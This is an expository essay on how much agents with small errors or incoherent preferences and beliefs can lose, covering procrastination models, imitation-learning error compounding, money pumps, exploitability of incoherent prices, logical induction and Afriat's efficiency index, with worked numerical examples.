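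The economics book *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* objects that approximate equilibrium makes too many predictions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant defection is still an equilibrium, and so is cooperating for 40 rounds and then defecting. The book's own example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Participants in experiments lost an average of $0.99 each by not playing their best responses. If players tolerate a loss of that size, approximate equilibrium allows offers of $5.00, but also every offer being $0.05. Allowing for small errors therefore keeps the theory correct but makes it much less informative.

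### Putting off a task

People often give more weight to a cost today than to the same cost tomorrow. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, studied an agent with this present bias. It counts the cost of its next step in full and multiplies all later costs by a number β below 1. It takes the first step of the route with the lowest total cost under this weighting, then recalculates. The agent is naive, meaning it doesn't expect to change its plan.

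In one of their examples, an agent with β = 1/2 has three routes to its goal.

| Route | Cost of each step | True total | Total as the agent sees it at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

Routes B and C share their first step. The agent sets out on B, which appears to have the lowest total. After that step, the rest of B looks like 8 + 4 = 12 and the rest of C looks like 2 + 8 = 10, so the agent switches to C. Its actual total is 26, the highest of any route, though it had not planned to take C when it started.

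A much smaller bias can do much more damage if the agent can keep putting the task off. Suppose a task takes 1 unit of effort today, and the effort required rises by 10% each day. Waiting takes no effort. An agent with β = 0.9 weighs tomorrow's effort as 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, less than 1, so it waits. The next day it faces the same comparison and waits again. If a deadline forces it to finish after 10 days, the task takes 2.6 times the original effort. After 50 days it takes 117 times as much, and after 100 days about 13,800 times.

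An agent with β above 1/1.1, or about 0.909, would finish on the first day and lose nothing, so a small enough bias is harmless in this task. But any bias can cause harm in some task, because in Kleinberg and Oren's construction the agent keeps waiting whenever the cost grows each day by a factor between 1 and 1/β. If β is 0.99 and the cost rises by 0.5% a day, the agent still waits, and after 1,000 days the cost is about 147 times the original.

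If the effort of finishing stays the same, the total loss grows only linearly with the delay. Kleinberg and Oren take this case from the economist George Akerlof, who kept putting off mailing a package. Suppose mailing it takes effort worth 90 and he loses 5 for each day he waits. With β = 0.9, today's effort feels like 100 and tomorrow's like 90, so waiting seems to save 10 and lose only 5. The total loss is 95 if he mails the package on day 1 and 590 if he mails it on day 100. The procrastinator loses a little each time, like the candidate who pays the dean for every swap, but no one else has to arrange the losses.

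Kleinberg and Oren proved that any task that multiplies costs exponentially contains a large version of the pattern in these examples, a long chain of states that each have their own way to the goal. They conjectured that this pattern is the worst case, and *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) confirmed it by proving a tight limit on the extra cost for tasks without the pattern.

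The damage also depends on how the bias varies and what the task requires. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, 2016) studies a bias that varies randomly from step to step, and finds that the worst-case ratio of actual to optimal cost can be constant or exponential in time, depending on the distribution of the bias. The damage is smaller if the goal is never more than a fixed distance away, or if every step brings it closer. *Present-Biased Optimization* (Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach, 2020) finds limits on the cost ratio in three of the four settings it studies, all except Kleinberg and Oren's original one.

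Removing options can help such an agent, although it could never help a consistent one. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student who must finish two projects in three weeks to earn a reward of 16. A week costs 1 if the student does no projects, 4 for one and 9 for two. With β = 1/2, the student plans to do both in the last week. When that week comes, the work costs 9 and the student values the reward at only 8, so the student drops out. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, the student finishes the course. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* proves that finding which options to remove is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

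### Copying an expert

Developers can train an agent to imitate an expert by showing it what the expert did in many situations. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that small errors can compound in such agents. For example, a car that learns from a careful driver may never see what the driver would do with two wheels off the road, so its training no longer helps once a small steering mistake puts it there.

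Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations like the expert's. After its first mistake, it may get every later step wrong. The chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most ε. A first mistake at step 1 of a task with T steps spoils T steps, one at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

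ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of T. If the agent returns to familiar situations immediately after each mistake, the expected number is only εT. The table shows the expected number of wrong steps for ε = 0.001.

| Steps in the task | Recovers immediately | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 |

In the last row, the agent that never recovers is wrong 90% of the time, although it would be 99.9% accurate if tested on the situations the expert encounters. The number of mistakes can't keep growing with the square of T, because the agent can make at most T mistakes in T steps.

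The growth is also linear if recovery is slow but takes a bounded number of steps. An agent that always gets back on track within ten steps makes at most about 10εT mistakes. The performance difference lemma gives another condition for linear growth. Suppose the agent errs with probability ε in the states it visits, rather than those the expert visits, and a single mistake followed by perfect behavior adds at most u to the loss. Its total loss is then at most uεT. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, as when a car goes over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the loss can still grow with T².

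Developers can therefore reduce the problem by training the agent in situations that its own mistakes create. Ross and Bagnell proposed two algorithms that train over several episodes and slowly shift control from the expert to the learned policy. They proved stronger guarantees for these algorithms and showed that they performed better on a 3D racing game and on *Mario Bros.* Their approach resembles Kakade and Langford's advice to start an agent in a wider range of states, because both give the agent experience it would not ordinarily get.

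### Small losses across a market

Errors can also add up across many agents. Suppose a firm has no costs and sells 2 − r units at price r, where r is its price relative to the amount of money in the economy. Its profit, r(2 − r), is highest at r = 1. If the amount of money rises by 5% and the firm raises its price by 5%, r stays at 1, and the firm's sales and real profit don't change. If the firm leaves its price alone, r falls to about 0.952. It then sells 4.8% more, but its real profit falls by only 0.23%.

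The profit curve is nearly flat around its peak, so the firm's loss grows with the square of its error, while its sales change in proportion to the error. With a 1% rise in the money supply, the firm would sell about 1% more and lose only 0.01% of its profit. The smaller the error, the larger its effect on output relative to the firm's loss. A firm could reasonably ignore a loss that small, but if many firms do so, a rise in the money supply changes the economy's total output.

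Economists call this behavior near-rational, a term that *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* takes from Akerlof and Janet Yellen's 1985 work. In a fully classical economy, prices absorb a change in demand and output stays the same. The paper shows that changes in demand can move total output even in a competitive economy if some firms follow the nearly rational policy of hiring and producing more whenever demand rises.

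Whether such errors spread depends on how the other agents respond. Suppose a tenth of the agents in a market overshoot by 1, and each of the others moves by s times the average overshoot A. Then A = 0.1 + 0.9sA, so A = 0.1/(1 − 0.9s). If the others ignore the errors (s = 0), the average overshoot is 0.1. If they imitate the errors (s = 0.9), it rises to 0.53. If they compensate for the errors (s = −0.9), it falls to 0.055.

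An auction can also magnify errors by selecting the worst one. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* describes auctioning a jar of pennies to about thirty friends, and claims that a jar worth $3 will sell for about $10. Bidders misjudge the contents in both directions, but the winner is usually whoever overestimates them most. If each of thirty bidders independently had a 5% chance of badly overbidding, there would be a 79% chance that at least one did.

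Individual errors can cancel out in elections. In voting experiments that the book describes, participants had to decide whether to pay a cost to vote. They often voted when it wasn't worth it, or stayed home when it was, yet exact equilibrium theory predicted overall results accurately. When one person votes too often, anyone else's vote is less likely to decide the election, so others have less reason to vote. Participants also made more mistakes when a mistake reduced their payoff only slightly. A model that includes this tendency describes individual choices much better than exact rationality does, but makes roughly the same predictions about the group.

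## Money pumps and how much an incoherent agent can lose

A trader who runs a money pump offers an agent only the swaps that it gets wrong, so the agent's errors don't cancel as they can in a market or an election, where no one picks which errors people make. The agent's loss then depends on how incoherent the agent is, how it handles a series of offers, and how often the trader can return.

The dean who takes the job candidate's money knows the candidate's preferences and can keep making offers, and the candidate judges each offer by itself. The dean could still profit without knowing the preferences. If he picked one of the other two contracts at random and offered it for $20, the candidate would accept half the time, so the dean would collect an average of $10 per offer instead of $20. Being able to repeat the offers matters more, because a single round of three swaps yields only $60.

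Memory also limits the loss. Suppose the candidate refuses to take back any contract he has given up. He pays $20 to swap A for C and $20 to swap C for B, then refuses to swap B for A, so his loss stops at $40. The refusal goes against his preferences, because he would rather pay another $20 for A than keep B.

Even an agent with coherent preferences can lose if it doesn't look ahead. Gustafsson describes an agent that prefers more money to less. A trader offers it an endless series of trades, each of which makes it richer. It can stop whenever it likes and keep its gains, but if it accepts every trade, it must return everything and pay a penalty. An agent that judges each offer separately never stops, so it pays the penalty. An agent with foresight couldn't be rationally required to accept every trade.

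### Pumps that work on an agent that looks ahead

Gustafsson wants to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, so he lets the agent know every offer in advance, because losing to a trader who knows more than you do is not a sign of irrationality. An agent with foresight escapes the standard pump by taking contract C and refusing further trades.

The dean could respond by repeating any offer that the candidate refuses, up to three offers in all. Reasoning backward from the last offer, the candidate sees that he would end up with B if he refused the first swap and with A minus the fee if he accepted it. He prefers A minus the fee, so he accepts. But this reasoning assumes that even after an irrational choice, he would choose rationally and expect himself to keep doing so. A candidate who expected one mistake to lead to others could rationally refuse the first swap.

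The pump that charges its fee at the start avoids this problem, because the candidate has to trust himself only at points he could reach without making a mistake.

Gustafsson extends the pump so that the agent pays over $1,000,000 at the first offer, provided that its preferences stay the same when every option gains or loses the same amount of money. One way to build such a pump is to put new offers in front of the old ones, each costing a penny more than the one after it. The agent foresees that it would accept the second offer, but it prefers the first even at an extra penny, so it accepts the first and never reaches the rest. About 100 million offers are enough to raise the first offer's price to $1,000,000.

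The proviso limits the loss. If the candidate had already lost most of his savings, he might need the extra $500 from contract B more than the prestige of A, and his preferences would no longer form a cycle. An agent whose preferences are cyclic only while it is less than $300 poorer than now can lose at most about $300 this way.

An agent might also avoid the pump by sticking to a plan such as "keep A". Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson rejects six versions of it. If the agent follows the plan against its preferences, he considers the choice irrational, because those preferences already reflect everything the agent cares about. If the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan, he argues, then its old preferences were at fault, which is what the money-pump argument set out to prove. Even if these objections show that a resolute agent is irrational, an agent that sticks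 to "keep A" pays nothing.

### Incomplete preferences and a rule about the past

An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. The 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems* gives the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers neither, even if a dollar is added to the egg. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg with the dollar.

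Such a gap makes a loss possible. The agent can swap the egg for the album, then give up the album and a dollar to get the egg back. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with the egg it started with and a dollar less. The agent isn't forced into this loss, since its preferences also allow it to refuse either swap.

Losses can add up over many offers. Suppose the agent flips a coin whenever its preferences don't settle a choice, and they never settle whether to pay $1 to swap the egg for the album or the album for the egg, however much money it has already lost. A trader who charges $1 for every swap will collect about $500 in 1,000 offers.

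The post proposes a rule that prevents this, under which the agent never chooses anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. An agent that gave up the egg for the album minus $1 will refuse the egg minus $2, so it loses only $1. Even if the agent forgets its past choices in 1% of cases, it accepts a further swap only about once in 200 offers and loses about $6 over the 1,000 offers.

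The rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backward from the last one. Such an agent gives up an option only if it can later reach something that isn't worse. The rule may later exclude some of the remaining options, but it can't force the agent to take an option it likes less than an excluded one. By transitivity, that option would also be worse than what the agent gave up. Every option ahead would then have been worse, and the agent would not have gone on. The job candidate's preferences are cyclic, not transitive, so his own rule about past contracts did go against his preferences.

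Gustafsson describes a money pump for incomplete preferences that does force a loss. The agent starts with the egg and knows it will get up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the trading.

| Offer | What the agent has if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The egg minus $1 |
| 2 | The egg minus $2 |
| 3 | The album |
| 4 | The album minus $1 |
| Refuses all four | The egg |

At the fourth offer, the agent could choose either way. So if it refuses the third, it may end up with the album minus $1, which is worse than the album, and it can't end up with anything it prefers to the album. A cautious agent therefore accepts the third offer. This means that at the second offer it is choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and it could again choose either way. If it refuses the first offer, it may end up with the egg minus $2, and it can't end up with anything it prefers to the egg minus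 $1. So it accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an egg it could have kept for free.

The rule about past options also blocks this pump. An agent that follows it won't take the album minus $1 after refusing the album, or the egg minus $2 after refusing the egg minus $1. The agent can safely refuse the first offer, because it will end up with either the egg or the album.

Gustafsson would object that the agent has no reason to follow the rule at the fourth offer. The album is no longer available, so the earlier refusal is a sunk cost, and the agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album minus $1. This objection is reasonable as a claim about what rationality requires, but much weaker as a prediction about AI systems, because the rule protects an agent that follows it whether or not rationality requires it to. Designers could build the rule in, and training that penalized wasted money might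 produce it.

Another reply is that an agent that always stands by its earlier choices behaves as if it had ranked the egg and the album all along, so following the rule completes its preferences one choice at a time. The agent avoids the loss whether or not this behavior amounts to maximizing a utility function.

The post's title refers to a common claim in AI safety that theorems show any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent that has gaps in its preferences and follows the rule. His pump against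 strict cycles doesn't need that assumption.

### Differences too small to notice

An agent can lose a lot without having a cycle of strict preferences. In another version of Gustafsson's coffee example, the drinker cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Her indifference is not transitive, because differences too small to taste add up to one she can taste.

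Suppose an agent holds something worth 100, cannot notice differences smaller than 1, and accepts any swap in which it notices no loss. A trader offers it something worth 99.1, then 98.2, then 97.3, and so on. Each swap loses the agent 0.9, which is too little for it to notice. After 111 swaps, it holds something worth 0.1. Each choice was within 1 of the best available at that moment, but the agent could have kept 100 by refusing every offer.

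The total loss of an agent caught in a money pump is the loss per choice times the number of choices, so a bound on the error in one choice limits the total only if the number of such choices is also bounded. An agent that was within 1 of optimal at every state, counting all later losses, could lose no more than 1 in total. It would have to take the later swaps into account at the first one.

The agent can protect itself more simply by refusing anything noticeably worse than what it started with. It accepts the first swap, since 99.1 is only 0.9 below 100. The second would take it to 98.2, which is 1.8 below its starting point, so it refuses. Its loss stays at 0.9 however many offers follow, and it cannot lose as much as 1 through any sequence of swaps.

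This protection works only while the agent remembers its starting point. If it treats whatever it holds each morning as its new starting point, the trader can take 0.9 a day and have nearly all of its 100 after 111 days. Even an agent that remembers its starting point can lose later gains. If it rises from 100 to 150, it can slide back to just above 99 without breaking its rule. It can prevent this by comparing each offer with the best thing it has ever held, but after an unavoidable loss it must lower that standard or refuse every offer.

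An agent can sometimes detect a difference between two options by comparing each with a third. The coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump and two, but she can tell that they differ because two lumps taste the same to her as three and one lump doesn't. Similarly, the agent can't distinguish 100 from 99.1 by comparing them, but it can notice that 100 is better than 98.2 and that 99.1 doesn't seem to be.

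The loss also depends on how the smallest difference the agent notices scales with its holdings. If it overlooks differences below 1% of what it holds, swaps that each cost 0.9% of its holdings will leave it with about half the starting amount after 77 swaps and about 1% after 510, but never with zero.

The loss builds up like this only if a trader chooses the swaps. If 111 swaps were each equally likely to gain or lose 0.9, the agent's holdings would typically change by about 9.5, as often up as down. An error therefore does much more damage when an adversary can exploit it than in ordinary circumstances, as in KataGo's losses.

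### Exploitability per unit staked

Incoherent beliefs, unlike the preferences above, have a standard measure of exploitability. Suppose an agent sets a price between 0 and 1 for each of several claims and will buy or sell at that price. A share in a claim pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A trader buys xᵢ shares of claim i at price qᵢ, or sells if xᵢ is negative, and the number of shares bought and sold adds up to at most 1. The trader's sure profit is its profit in the worst possible case, and exploitability is the largest sure profit it can arrange:

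exploitability = max over trades x of [min over possible cases of Σ xᵢ(wᵢ − qᵢ)],

where wᵢ is 1 if claim i is true in that case and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent prices an event at 0.52 and its negation at 0.51. These prices add up to 1.03 instead of 1. The trader sells the agent half a share of each and receives 0.26 + 0.255 = 0.515. Exactly one of the two claims will be true, so the trader pays out 0.5 and makes a sure profit of 0.015 per unit staked.

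The nearest coherent prices are 0.505 and 0.495, each 0.015 away from the agent's, and this distance equals the agent's exploitability. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates a known result that exploitability always equals the distance to the nearest coherent prices, measured by the largest change in any single price. At coherent prices, every trade has an expected profit of zero under the probabilities that match the prices, so no trade profits in every case. Moving each price by at most d changes the profit on one share's worth of trades by at most d, so exploitability can't exceed the distance. The minimax theorem, a standard result about two-sided optimization, shows that some trade guarantees a profit equal to the full distance.

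Earlier researchers divided the sure loss by other amounts. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, treats each bet as an investment by both sides and divides the sure loss by the amount that one side or the other invests. In the example, the agent puts up 0.515. The trader could lose 0.24 on one bet and 0.245 on the other, or 0.485 in all if the bets are taken separately. The agent's sure loss is then 2.9% of its own stake, 3.1% of the trader's and 1.5% of the total, so a rate of incoherence can't be interpreted without knowing which stake it refers to. *Measures of incoherence* (2002), by the same three, adds a neutral viewpoint to those of the bookmaker and the gambler.

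Exploitability counts only guaranteed losses. An agent that prices an event at 0.62 and its negation at 0.38 has zero exploitability. If the event's real chance is 0.5, a trader who knows this can earn 0.12 per share on average, eight times the sure profit in the first example. An agent with coherent prices can therefore lose much more than one with slightly incoherent prices that are closer to the truth.

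### Traders who check only a few questions

Traders may not find every inconsistency. Dragonevskiy defines a hierarchy of traders, indexed by k, who can combine at most k logically related claims in a trade, and proves that an agent's exploitability by such a trader equals the largest distance from coherence within any set of claims the trader can combine.

A trader who can combine only a few bets can miss a large incoherence. Suppose an agent gives each of 100 candidates a 10% chance of winning an election that only one can win. A trader limited to ten candidates can't make a sure profit, because the prices of any ten add up to exactly 1. If the trader can combine all 100, it can sell the agent a hundredth of a share in each, receive 0.1 and pay out at most 0.01, for a sure profit of 0.09 per unit staked.

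Checking every set of k claims for inconsistencies is feasible when k is small and fixed, because the work grows only as a power of the number of claims. Among 1,000 claims, there are 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and 41 billion sets of four, though only the logically related ones matter. Checking full coherence is NP-hard. Dragonevskiy infers that any agent with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some k. That is too strong for agents with simple sets of claims, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in particular cases.

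Small local errors add up along a chain of reasoning. Suppose an agent starts from a claim it is 99% sure of and takes ten steps, each using one further premise that it is also 99% sure of. If its confidence in each conclusion falls at most 0.01 below the minimum that its confidence in the premises allows, its doubt about the final conclusion can reach 0.01 + 10 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.21, compared with 0.11 if it made no local errors. After 50 steps, the upper limit on its doubt exceeds 1 and no longer restricts its confidence. This limit grows linearly with the number of steps, unlike the compounding losses of an imitating agent that never recovers from its mistakes.

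Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, presents degrees of incoherence as an attractive answer to the complaint that perfect coherence is too much to ask of humans. Without such degrees, a person whose beliefs are very slightly incoherent counts as no better than one whose beliefs are wildly incoherent.

### Limited profit over unlimited time

Mathematics is an especially hard case, because a fully coherent agent would already be certain of every theorem and so could never learn anything just by thinking. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, propose using rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about mathematics. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction in 2016, which limits the total profit that certain traders can make, however long they trade.

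A logical inductor works like a bookmaker that updates its prices for mathematical and logical claims every day while a separate process keeps proving theorems. A trader is a program whose running time grows no faster than some power of the number of days so far. It exploits the bookmaker if, in the cases that the theorems proved so far don't rule out, its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. An agent is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

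The definition of a logical inductor allows any finite loss. Suppose an agent prices a new event at 0.52 and its negation at 0.51 every day for a million days, then behaves as a logical inductor. A trader that stakes one unit a day collects 15,000 over the million days and can't make unlimited profit afterward, so the agent still qualifies. A second agent's sure loss is 0.015 per unit on the first day, half that on the second, a third of it on the third, and so on forever. The same trader makes only about 0.22 from this agent in a million days, but its profit slowly grows past any limit, so this agent does not qualify.

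Shrinking the errors faster wouldn't necessarily protect the second agent, because the definition limits how much a trader can lose but not how much it can stake. If the sure loss on day t were 0.015/t² per unit staked, a trader could stake t² units that day and make 0.015 every day.

A logical inductor's prices may be far from coherent on any particular day, and its exploitability per unit could be large for the next thousand years. But no pattern of errors that an efficient trader could profit from without serious risk will go on forever. An agent that always priced an event and its negation at a total of 1.03 would not be a logical inductor, because a simple program could profit by selling both. A trader that needs too much computing time to count as efficient could still make unlimited profits from a logical inductor, for example by proving theorems long before it learns of them.

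An agent with low exploitability per unit can still lose an unlimited total if it keeps trading. It can also be very exploitable for a while even when there is a finite limit on the total profit others can make from it. To estimate how much an agent could lose this year, a developer needs both a bound on exploitability per unit and a limit on how much the agent can trade.

### When a small exploitability is worth removing

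Gustafsson thinks it is irrelevant whether an agent will ever meet a money pump, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. It does matter to the agent's owner, because the yearly loss is the exploitability per unit times the number of units the agent trades with people who exploit it. At 0.015 per unit, an agent that trades 10,000 units a year loses 150 if all of its trade is with exploiters and 1.5 if only 1% is.

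Removing the inconsistency may take a lot of computation, but the agent can protect itself without finding it. It can buy a little below its stated price and sell a little above it. With a margin of 0.015 each way, the agent in the first example buys at 0.505 and 0.495, which add up to 1, so a trader no longer profits by selling it both claims. This works in general because some set of coherent prices lies within 0.015 of the agent's prices, and no trader can make a sure profit from an agent that never offers better terms than coherent prices do. The smallest margin that works equals the agent's exploitability.

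The wider margin also loses honest business. Suppose it drives away a tenth of the agent's honest trade, on which the agent would have earned 0.05 per unit. If all 10,000 units were honest trade, that would cost 50 a year. The margin is worth having only if more than a quarter of the trade is with exploiters, since at exactly a quarter the sure losses and the lost earnings are both 37.5. But this comparison treats exploiters' share of trade as fixed. Once one trader discovers the error, it can repeat the trade as often as the agent allows, so an agent with no fixed limit on trading needs protection even if exploiters are rare.

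Coherence also improves accuracy, even when no one is trying to exploit the agent. Dragonevskiy extends a known result that moving incoherent prices to the nearest coherent ones, by Euclidean distance, lowers their total squared error whatever turns out to be true. In the example, this lowers a total squared error of about 0.5 by 0.00045. The improvement shrinks with the square of the inconsistency, while the sure loss shrinks only in proportion to it. The risk of exploitation is therefore the main reason to correct small inconsistencies.

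### People who lost money to a pump

Experiments on preference reversal show how people respond when someone exploits them. Participants compare a bet with a high chance of a small prize to one with a low chance of a large prize. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose someone values the riskier bet at £5 and the safer one at £3.50, but would choose the safer one. A trader can sell them the riskier bet for £5, swap it for the safer one and buy that back for £3.50, making £1.50 each time.

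Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put people through such cycles. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, participants whose choices and prices conflicted had to make the losing trades. They quickly learned to give answers that the experimenters couldn't exploit, and applied what they had learned to new pairs of bets. In later experiments that Loomes and colleagues review, the effect also appeared in hypothetical gambles over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Teaching people about money pumps with invented examples, without taking their money, also worked.

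This is good evidence that people can become more coherent when the loss is obvious and follows within minutes. It is weaker evidence about everyday life, where open money pumping is mostly confined to confidence tricks, as Loomes and colleagues point out. People probably avoid those more through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than through consistent preferences. An agent could likewise avoid most pumps by refusing a series of offers from a stranger, without becoming any more coherent.

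Loomes and colleagues tested what happens when people trade repeatedly but nobody exploits their inconsistencies. The 175 participants stated buying and selling prices for both bets in six rounds of auctions, and later chose between the bets directly. The table shows how many participants' prices conflicted with their choice.

| Conflict | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet, set a higher selling price on the riskier | 49 | 42 |
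| Chose the riskier bet, set a higher selling price on the safer | 10 | 19 |
| Chose the safer bet, set a higher buying price on the riskier | 39 | 41 |
| Chose the riskier bet, set a higher buying price on the safer | 10 | 12 |

The total number of conflicts rose slightly, from 59 to 61 for selling prices and from 49 to 53 for buying prices. Another inconsistency shrank over the same rounds. People at first asked an average of £1.46 more to sell the riskier bet than they would pay to buy it, but only £0.53 more by the sixth round.

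People in the auctions could learn that they had missed a good sale or paid more than they wanted to, but nothing showed them when their price for a bet conflicted with their choice between bets, because no one was trading on that conflict.

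## Whether nearly coherent choices imply nearly maximizing a utility function

In the first round of those auctions, about two thirds of the participants set selling prices that agreed with their choices. An agent that breaks any of the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, even slightly, has no utility function that represents its preferences, so the theorem doesn't show that such people nearly maximize one. To show that, we need a measure of how close an agent is to coherence, a measure of how close it is to maximizing a utility function, and a proof that connects the two.

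### How much of a budget a shopper wastes

Economists have a measure of how nearly coherent a consumer's choices are. Suppose a shopper spends $30 a week on apples and bread, and prices change from one week to the next.

| | Apples, per kilo | Bread, per loaf | What she buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 6 kilos, 12 loaves | $27 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 11 kilos, 8 loaves | $24 |

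In week 1 she could have bought the second basket and had $3 left, so she seems to prefer the first. In week 2 she could have bought the first basket and had $6 left, so she seems to prefer the second. If she always likes having more, no utility function fits both purchases.

The economist Sydney Afriat proposed an efficiency index for such cases in the early 1970s. It measures how far every budget must shrink, by the same proportion, before the contradictions disappear. Once the budgets fall just below 90% of their original size, the shopper can no longer afford the second basket in week 1, and that week's purchase no longer shows that she prefers the first, so her index is 0.9. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat’s Efficiency Index*, interpret the index as showing how much more an agent spends than it needs to reach its utility targets.

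So nearly coherent consumer choices do imply nearly maximizing a utility function. If the index is 0.9, there is a utility function by which every basket the shopper chose was at least as good as any basket costing less than 90% of her budget. In this example, the function ranks the second basket higher, and by that function she wasted $3 in week 1. Measuring the shortfall in money also avoids the need for a unit of utility, which a ranking of baskets doesn't provide.

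The index can miss contradictions. If the shopper had bought 10 kilos and 10 loaves in week 2, that basket would have cost exactly $30 in either week. Her choices would still conflict, but any cut to her budget, however small, would remove the conflict, so her index would be 1. Murphy and Banerjee found that cases like this made up most of the violations in three of the four studies they reviewed. A high index also doesn't identify which utility function fits best. According to *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024), minimizing the standard measures of error usually doesn't find it.

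### When the budgets hardly test the agent

A high index is strong evidence of consistent preferences only if an agent without them would probably have scored lower. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed checking this by calculating how often random choices from the same budgets would violate the axioms.

Suppose a random shopper spends the full $30 each week and is equally likely to pick any point on the budget line. Her purchases conflict only if she buys less than 10 kilos of apples in week 1, when apples are cheap, and less than 10 loaves of bread in week 2, when bread is cheap. Each has a probability of 1/3, so her purchases conflict one time in nine. Her index is at least 0.9 about 93% of the time, so the first shopper's 0.9 is a poor score.

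More budgets make a better test, because 25 budgets give 300 pairs that could conflict. But the budget lines must cross. If only the shopper's income changed and prices stayed the same, someone who always spent all her money could never violate the axioms, so every random shopper would have an index of 1.

### Nearly maximizing expected utility

Afriat's index tests whether an agent maximizes some utility function, which is a weaker requirement than maximizing expected utility. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two accounts pays out. A point costs $1 in the first account and $2 in the second, and someone with $30 puts 6 points in the first and 12 in the second. Swapping the two amounts would have given the same chances of the same payoffs for $24, leaving $6 to buy more points. The choice therefore doesn't maximize expected utility for anyone who always prefers more points. The index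 is still 1, its highest value, because it only measures inconsistency between purchases and there is only one purchase here.

*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) proposes a measure that does detect this mistake. It uses one utility function of money to explain all of an agent's choices, but lets the agent misjudge the relative odds of any two states by a factor of up to 1 + e, differently in each choice. The measure is the smallest e for which such a utility function exists. In the example, the agent acts as if the second account were twice as likely to pay, so e is 1.

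Their first theorem shows that if choices fit expected utility with errors of size e in the odds, they also fit with errors of size e in perceived relative prices instead, or in the relative weight the agent puts on utility in different states.

Their second theorem gives a test that uses only prices, known probabilities and choices. In the simplest case, if an agent buys more in one state than in another, the first state's price divided by its probability can be at most 1 + e times the same ratio for the second state. For longer chains of comparisons, the test multiplies such ratios together and the limit becomes (1 + e)^m, where m counts the errors that don't cancel along the chain. So if a chain with m = 2 exceeds the limit for e = 0 by a factor of 2, errors as small as about e = 0.41 can explain it. Choices pass the test at a given e if and only if errors of that size can explain them.

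The theorems assume a finite set of choices over money and an agent whose utility is increasing and concave, so the agent doesn't seek risk. Echenique and colleagues applied them to three experiments in which 3,724 people each divided points between two equally likely accounts on 25 budgets. Only five people fit expected utility exactly. The median e was between 2.1 and 2.7, so the typical participant made at least one choice, or chain of choices, that implied odds wrong by a factor of more than 3. Even people with an Afriat index close to 1 varied widely in e.

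These figures exaggerate how badly people usually choose, since e reflects the worst of a person's choices. In one experiment, 172 people had the same e of 3.59 because of a single budget on which one account cost 4.6 times as much as the other. Echenique and colleagues say that the size of e is hard to interpret and suggest recalculating it without the one or two most extreme choices.

### Nearly satisfying the independence axiom

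There is also a short proof for lotteries in general. Suppose an agent gives every lottery a score V and picks the one with the highest score, which means that its preferences are complete and transitive. Its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. If it maximized expected utility, some such score for a mixture of two lotteries would equal the weighted average of their scores. Suppose instead that the two can differ by up to δ:

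|V(pL + (1 − p)M) − pV(L) − (1 − p)V(M)| ≤ δ, for all lotteries L and M and every probability p.

Now let U be the expected utility when the agent's scores for sure outcomes are used as utilities. To compare V with U for a lottery over four outcomes, we split it into two lotteries over two outcomes each. Replacing the score of the whole lottery with the average score of the halves changes it by at most δ. Replacing the score of each half with the average score of its two outcomes changes the result by at most δ again, because an average of errors no larger than δ is itself no larger than δ. V and U therefore differ by at most 2δ for this lottery.

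Each doubling of the number of outcomes requires one more split, so for n outcomes the difference is at most δ × log₂ n, with the logarithm rounded up. An agent can overestimate the option it chooses and underestimate the best one, so its choice falls short of the best expected utility by at most twice the difference. If δ is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04 with four outcomes, 0.2 with a thousand and 0.4 with a million.

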